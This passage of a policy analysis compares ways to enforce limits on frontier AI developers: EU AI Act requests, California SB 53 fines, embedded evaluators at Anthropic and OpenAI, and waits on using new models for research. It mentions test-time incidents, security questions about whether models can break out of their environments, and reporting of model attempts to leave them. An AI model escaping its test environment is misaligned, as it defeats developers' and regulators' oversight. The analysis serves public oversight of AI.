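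The European Union faces a similar dispute over its AI Act, which its AI Office gained powers to enforce on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents about the incidents, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

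The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers think it covers both companies' incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype it never meant to release, and the exemption seems to fit the prototype better than a commercial product.

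The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. For now, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Italy's experience should worry the Commission, because the Garante spent three years on a case that it lost over jurisdiction.

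### Warnings, publicity and the companies' own decisions

| Case | Warning | Company's response | Next official step | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Order, 30 March 2023 | Changes and restored service, 28 April 2023 | Fine in November 2024, annulled in March 2026 | Complied, then contested the fine |
| ChatGPT and minors | State letters, August to December 2025 | Parental controls in September, age estimates in January 2026 | Subpoena in June 2026, suits in June and October | Complied in part |
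| xAI's turbines | Notice of a private lawsuit, June 2025 | Said it was complying with the law; had already applied for a permit in January | County permit in July 2025, federal rule in January 2026 | Contested the claim, having worked around the rules |
| Grok's images | Ofcom's demand, 5 January 2026 | Limits on 9 and 14 January | Investigations in Britain and California | Worked around the demand, then complied in part |
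| OpenAI's testing | 15-state letter, early August 2026 | Pause and safeguards announced on 18 August | Subpoenas in August and September, suit in November | Complied in part, disputed on disclosure |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal requests, October 2026 | Both replied | Possible investigations in December or January | Too early to classify |

A change made before a warning cannot be a response to it, although a company may act early because it expects one. Official action probably caused OpenAI's changes in Italy, since the company returned only after meeting published conditions. Meta's deletion of its guidelines was more likely a response to publicity than to the attorneys general. OpenAI's parental controls came so soon after a grieving family's lawsuit that nobody outside the company can say how much the states' first letter contributed. OpenAI's first restrictions on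 testing resulted from its own discovery of the incident and the attention the incident attracted.

Companies also have reasons to misreport their motives. A company that says it acted on its own judgement looks responsible and avoids conceding that a regulator was right. An attorney general has a reason to claim credit for a change that was already coming.

Four official disputes are too recent to judge: California's suit, Alabama's investigation, the October suits over ChatGPT's effects on users, and the EU's inquiry. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law in any of them. It is also too early to tell whether the new limits on testing will last once OpenAI faces pressure to train its next models quickly.

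## Which enforcement designs suit frontier AI?

OpenAI chose its new limits on testing and can drop them at any time. A government that wants lasting limits could fine AI developers, restrict what they sell, place examiners in their offices, control how they train and use models, or hold them to voluntary commitments with deadlines. California's fines are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue, and a restriction on sales can miss a model that a company uses only internally. Examiners can see internal use, but the outside evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI have no power to stop it. A limit on using new models for AI research would address internal use more directly, if a regulator could check that companies obeyed it.

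### What differs from drugs and banks

A drug maker earns nothing from a new drug until the drug can be sold, but an AI developer can use a new model to work on code and experiments for the next one before releasing it. The incidents of summer 2026 also happened during testing, so a regulator whose powers begin at release may act too late.

Release can also be irreversible. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can then copy and run the model. A regulator can make a company shut down a service on the company's own servers, but it can't recall every copy of published weights.

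The technology may also change faster than a legal case can proceed. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

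The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

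The FDA takes about 20 months to go from an inspection to a confirmed correction. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would improve as much in those 20 months as they used to in 40. At METR's lower and upper figures, they would make 26 or 60 months' worth of progress at the old pace. In most of the earlier cases, growth exposed more customers to much the same product. With frontier AI, the product changes too, so a remedy designed for one model may not suit its successor.

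Only about half a dozen American companies train frontier models, so a regulator could get to know each of them far better than the FDA can know thousands of food plants.

### Fines

California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a framework for managing serious risks and to report certain incidents. A large developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Legislators had cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

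Meta, which also trains frontier models, had revenue of $165 billion in 2024, or about $19 million an hour. The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals just over three minutes of that revenue. The maximum for 80 violations, $80 million, equals a little over four hours. A company with annual revenue of $8.8 billion takes in $1 million in about an hour.

A fixed maximum penalty becomes weaker each year as a company grows. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If a company kept growing tenfold a year, a penalty equal to an hour of its revenue now would equal six minutes of its revenue next year.

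Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum adjusts to the company's size. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. But the percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue has grown tenfold since then, the maximum fine is only about one day of current revenue.

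Facebook's 2019 penalty was 9 percent of a year's revenue, three times the EU maximum. Less than four years later, the FTC accused the company of violating its new order as well. A fine also leaves an AI model in use unless the regulator orders the company to withdraw it.

Fines may suit reporting duties better, because a company has little reason to withhold a report unless the contents would embarrass it. Lawmakers could fine a company for each day a report is late and base the amount on its current revenue. Penalizing a company for violating its own framework turns its promises into legal duties, which is valuable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise very little.

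The $1 million maximum penalty looks odd given the size of the possible harm. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", and Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition, which includes a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than $1 billion in damage. That is a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation. A company that caused such damage would also face lawsuits under other laws, but only after the damage had occurred.

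### Restricting sales

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the EU market, The Next Web reported that month. Restricting access is a stronger power than fining. Italy's experience suggests that it could work quickly, since OpenAI changed ChatGPT within 29 days of losing its Italian users. A restriction also costs a growing company more the longer it lasts, as with the limit on N26's new customers.

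A government could go further and require approval before release. The case for this is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. In the earlier example, an immediate stop was justified once the chance of danger reached 20 percent, because the possible harm was four times the loss from a mistaken stop. Those numbers might suit a model that runs only on the developer's servers, where the harm ends once the regulator takes the model offline. With published weights, the harm also includes any damage people do with copies in later years. If that makes the total harm 20 times the loss, the threshold falls to just under 5 percent.

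Juul sold its e-cigarettes throughout the five years that its application was pending, so the approval requirement did not keep them off the market. For such a requirement to work for AI, a developer would have to wait for approval before selling anything. The regulator would then be under heavy pressure to decide quickly, and it would need people who can judge the evidence.

Internal use is the larger gap. A company that fails to get approval could still use its best model for its own research. It would lose sales, but it could gain on its rivals. The AI Act's exemption for research may protect this use, although the Commission has not yet settled how far the exemption reaches. California's SB 53 requires developers to give state officials summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so officials may learn of a danger that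 the public does not, but the law gives them no general power to order the company to stop using the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would close this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He says the government should be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable (quoted in Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He expects many problems with such a power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

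### Examiners inside the company

A regulator has to know about a dangerous internal use to block it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied six METR staff with equipment and office space. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

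METR's work on the pace of research shows why access matters. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

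The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

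However, the public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. That concern is legitimate, but a company worried about embarrassment could give the same explanation. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

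Anthropic also cancelled one planned check midway through. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making its models more capable and making them safe. METR had reached no conclusion when Anthropic dropped the check, so nothing suggests that the company was hiding a bad result. But a bank could not cancel part of a Federal Reserve examination this way.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November involves four "embedded assessors", as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the access falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like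 contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research has published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Time and team | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Certain sensitive findings |
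| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | An agreed scope covering training, evaluations and internal use | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

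The last restriction on Transluce matters most for public oversight. Its staff can examine at least one internal-only model, a kind that release rules miss, but they cannot publish what they find about it. They will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They can also tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes rules that limit assessors' conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive discussion. The assessors also cannot read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over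 time.

Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. It is too early to know who is right about the original agreement. The dispute is still awkward for OpenAI, because an evaluator that depends on an invitation has little recourse except to complain publicly.

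Companies also have some say over when problems are made public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for security flaws, since publishing early would help attackers. A fixed limit, perhaps 30 days unless an independent body agrees to more, would stop a company from using an unfinished repair to delay bad news.

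### Giving examiners legal power

Bank supervision is the closest precedent for resident examiners. It generally seems to make banks safer, but Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its examiners had more access than any AI evaluator has today. Those examiners had legal powers they could have used sooner, whereas AI evaluators cannot make a developer fix the problems they find.

A public supervisor could combine access to AI companies with authority over them. Financial supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They review routine reports continuously and investigate particular subjects in depth when something seems wrong. In AI, the routine reports might cover alerts from a company's own monitoring systems, any attempt by a model to leave its test environment, and new ways of using models in research. The supervisor would also need authority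 to delay or stop an activity. Without it, the supervisor could do little more than METR can about a developing problem.

Such a team would be affordable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank companies. Staffing six AI developers at the same level would take 90 to 120 people, about a tenth of the FTC's staff. METR's study of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Developers could pay for supervision through fees, as regulated firms do in several industries, provided the law sets the fees and the companies cannot withhold them.

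In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues propose building on SB 53. They describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench poor policies if they act before they understand the risks but leave the public exposed if they wait. Their answer is to let companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They want California to

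- strengthen the organizations that evaluate and assess models,
- make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and
- prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

The report also discusses practical choices, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, so California's choices may spread.

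This approach suits a field in which experts still disagree about how to measure danger. Better incident reports would be especially useful, because SB 53's threshold was too high to cover the Hugging Face incident. But checking a company's claims does not stop a dangerous project, and waiting for more evidence becomes riskier if models are improving twice as fast. A legislature could adopt the reporting rules now and let examiners impose a short, reviewable pause while evidence accumulates.

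### Limits on training and internal use

A legislature could also write the pause into law and have a measurement trigger it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project calls this kind of policy "pacing the frontier", which it defines as controlling when a country's developers create AI above a specified level of capability.

Anthropic has voluntarily tried a small version of this. It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

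Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Each week of delay would therefore postpone them by about 8 to 12 hours. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when training begins. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can do a company a lot of commercial harm and still do little to slow dangerous capabilities.

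Lifland expects more from a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to trying 14 days.

| Measure | Median delay estimated by Lifland's group |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
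| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months before fully automated AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months before nearly all white-collar work |

These are forecasts from a model, with wide ranges around each median. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to an AI model. The comparison still makes sense, because if AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, a rule that keeps the newest AI out of research should slow progress more than a rule that postpones one training run.

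A limit on the size of training runs would probably miss the problem. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were relying on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. SB 53 still identifies frontier models by how much computing was used to train them.

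A trigger based on research speed would measure the danger more directly, but companies and regulators could argue about the number for months. Suppose a law required a waiting period once a developer was progressing at twice its earlier rate. METR's main benchmark estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could argue that it had not reached the limit, and a regulator could argue just as confidently that it probably had. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the top score, so the trigger could miss progress, just as triggers based on capital missed Silicon Valley Bank's losses because accounting rules hid them.

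The regulator could avoid this argument by choosing the tests and the method of analysis before it knows the result. It could also start the waiting period when the upper end of the plausible range passes the limit, and let the developer end the wait by producing better evidence. That would cause more mistaken pauses, but the developer, rather than the public, would bear the consequences of the developer's uncertainty.

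Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Like the cap on N26, it would limit something an examiner can count, which is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. But someone would have to separate the computing used for research from the computing used to serve customers or do safety work. Anthropic cancelled METR's check of how it divides its computing, which suggests that a regulator would need a legal right to the records. Companies might also relabel research as safety work, as Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the export limits.

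### Voluntary commitments with deadlines

Legislation could take years, and several companies have agreed to act sooner. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

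These promises are easier to check than most because they have dates, and each company is due to have an auditor by New Year's Day. However, a company can choose its auditor a month before it learns the standards the auditor is supposed to apply, and "auditor" could mean anything from a team with METR's access to a consultant who reviews paperwork.

OpenAI has already shown how a company can narrow a promise. Mowshowitz notes that when it announced its embedded assessors, the company said it was meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. Signing the accord did not in itself make OpenAI liable to a fine for the difference. A prosecutor might still be able to use a public promise to argue that the company misled its customers. California is already suing OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices,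 and the case may show whether that argument works.

Competition makes voluntary limits hard to keep. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. Altman said in July that OpenAI had paused its training after the Hugging Face incident, and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. A company that pauses alone bears all the commercial cost, while its rivals share the benefit. A legal limit on every company would remove much of that disadvantage.

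Voluntary commitments are still useful as experiments. If Anthropic publishes what happened during its 14-day waiting periods, lawmakers will have some idea of the burden a mandatory one would impose. The accord's auditors could also show which records an examiner needs. But the government has so far announced only a date, and it should probably decide in advance what it will do if a company misses it.

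### Objections to stronger powers

A regulator with the power to stop training will sometimes stop safe work. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary, secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep pauses short and have an independent body review them within weeks. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to the developer, which faces the same uncertainty and profits from going ahead.

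Regulators may also lack people who can make these judgements. Experts are few and tend to know the companies well. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. None of this shows bias, and the last move gives California expertise it needs. But an examiner who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it.

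A public agency with a legal right of entry would have an advantage over an invited evaluator because it could criticise companies without losing access to them. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The agency would still need to pay its examiners more than governments usually offer, and to impose a waiting period before they could join a company they had supervised.

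Large companies could also use regulation to protect themselves from smaller rivals. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports one complaint that followed, that the signatories wanted rules that would benefit their employers. Limiting the strictest rules to the few companies at the frontier would partly answer this complaint, because a small start-up would not have to pay for resident examiners.

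Slowing AI development could also delay new medicines and other benefits, which is one reason Amodei rejects a complete pause. How much these benefits are delayed depends on what the regulator limits. A ban on releasing a model keeps it from hospitals and scientists, whereas Amodei's waiting period would only stop a developer from using the model to build more capable ones, so customers could use it in the meantime. The rule would need to cover customers that are rival developers, or they could use the model to speed up their own research.

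The hardest objection is that developers in other countries would keep going. Uber moved its cars to Arizona in a day. A frontier developer would need much longer to move its data centres and staff, but a Chinese rival would not have to move. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delayed the most capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months, as Lifland's group estimates, it would use up about 30 to 80 percent of that lead. Amodei seems to think domestic limits of this size could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an agreement with China.
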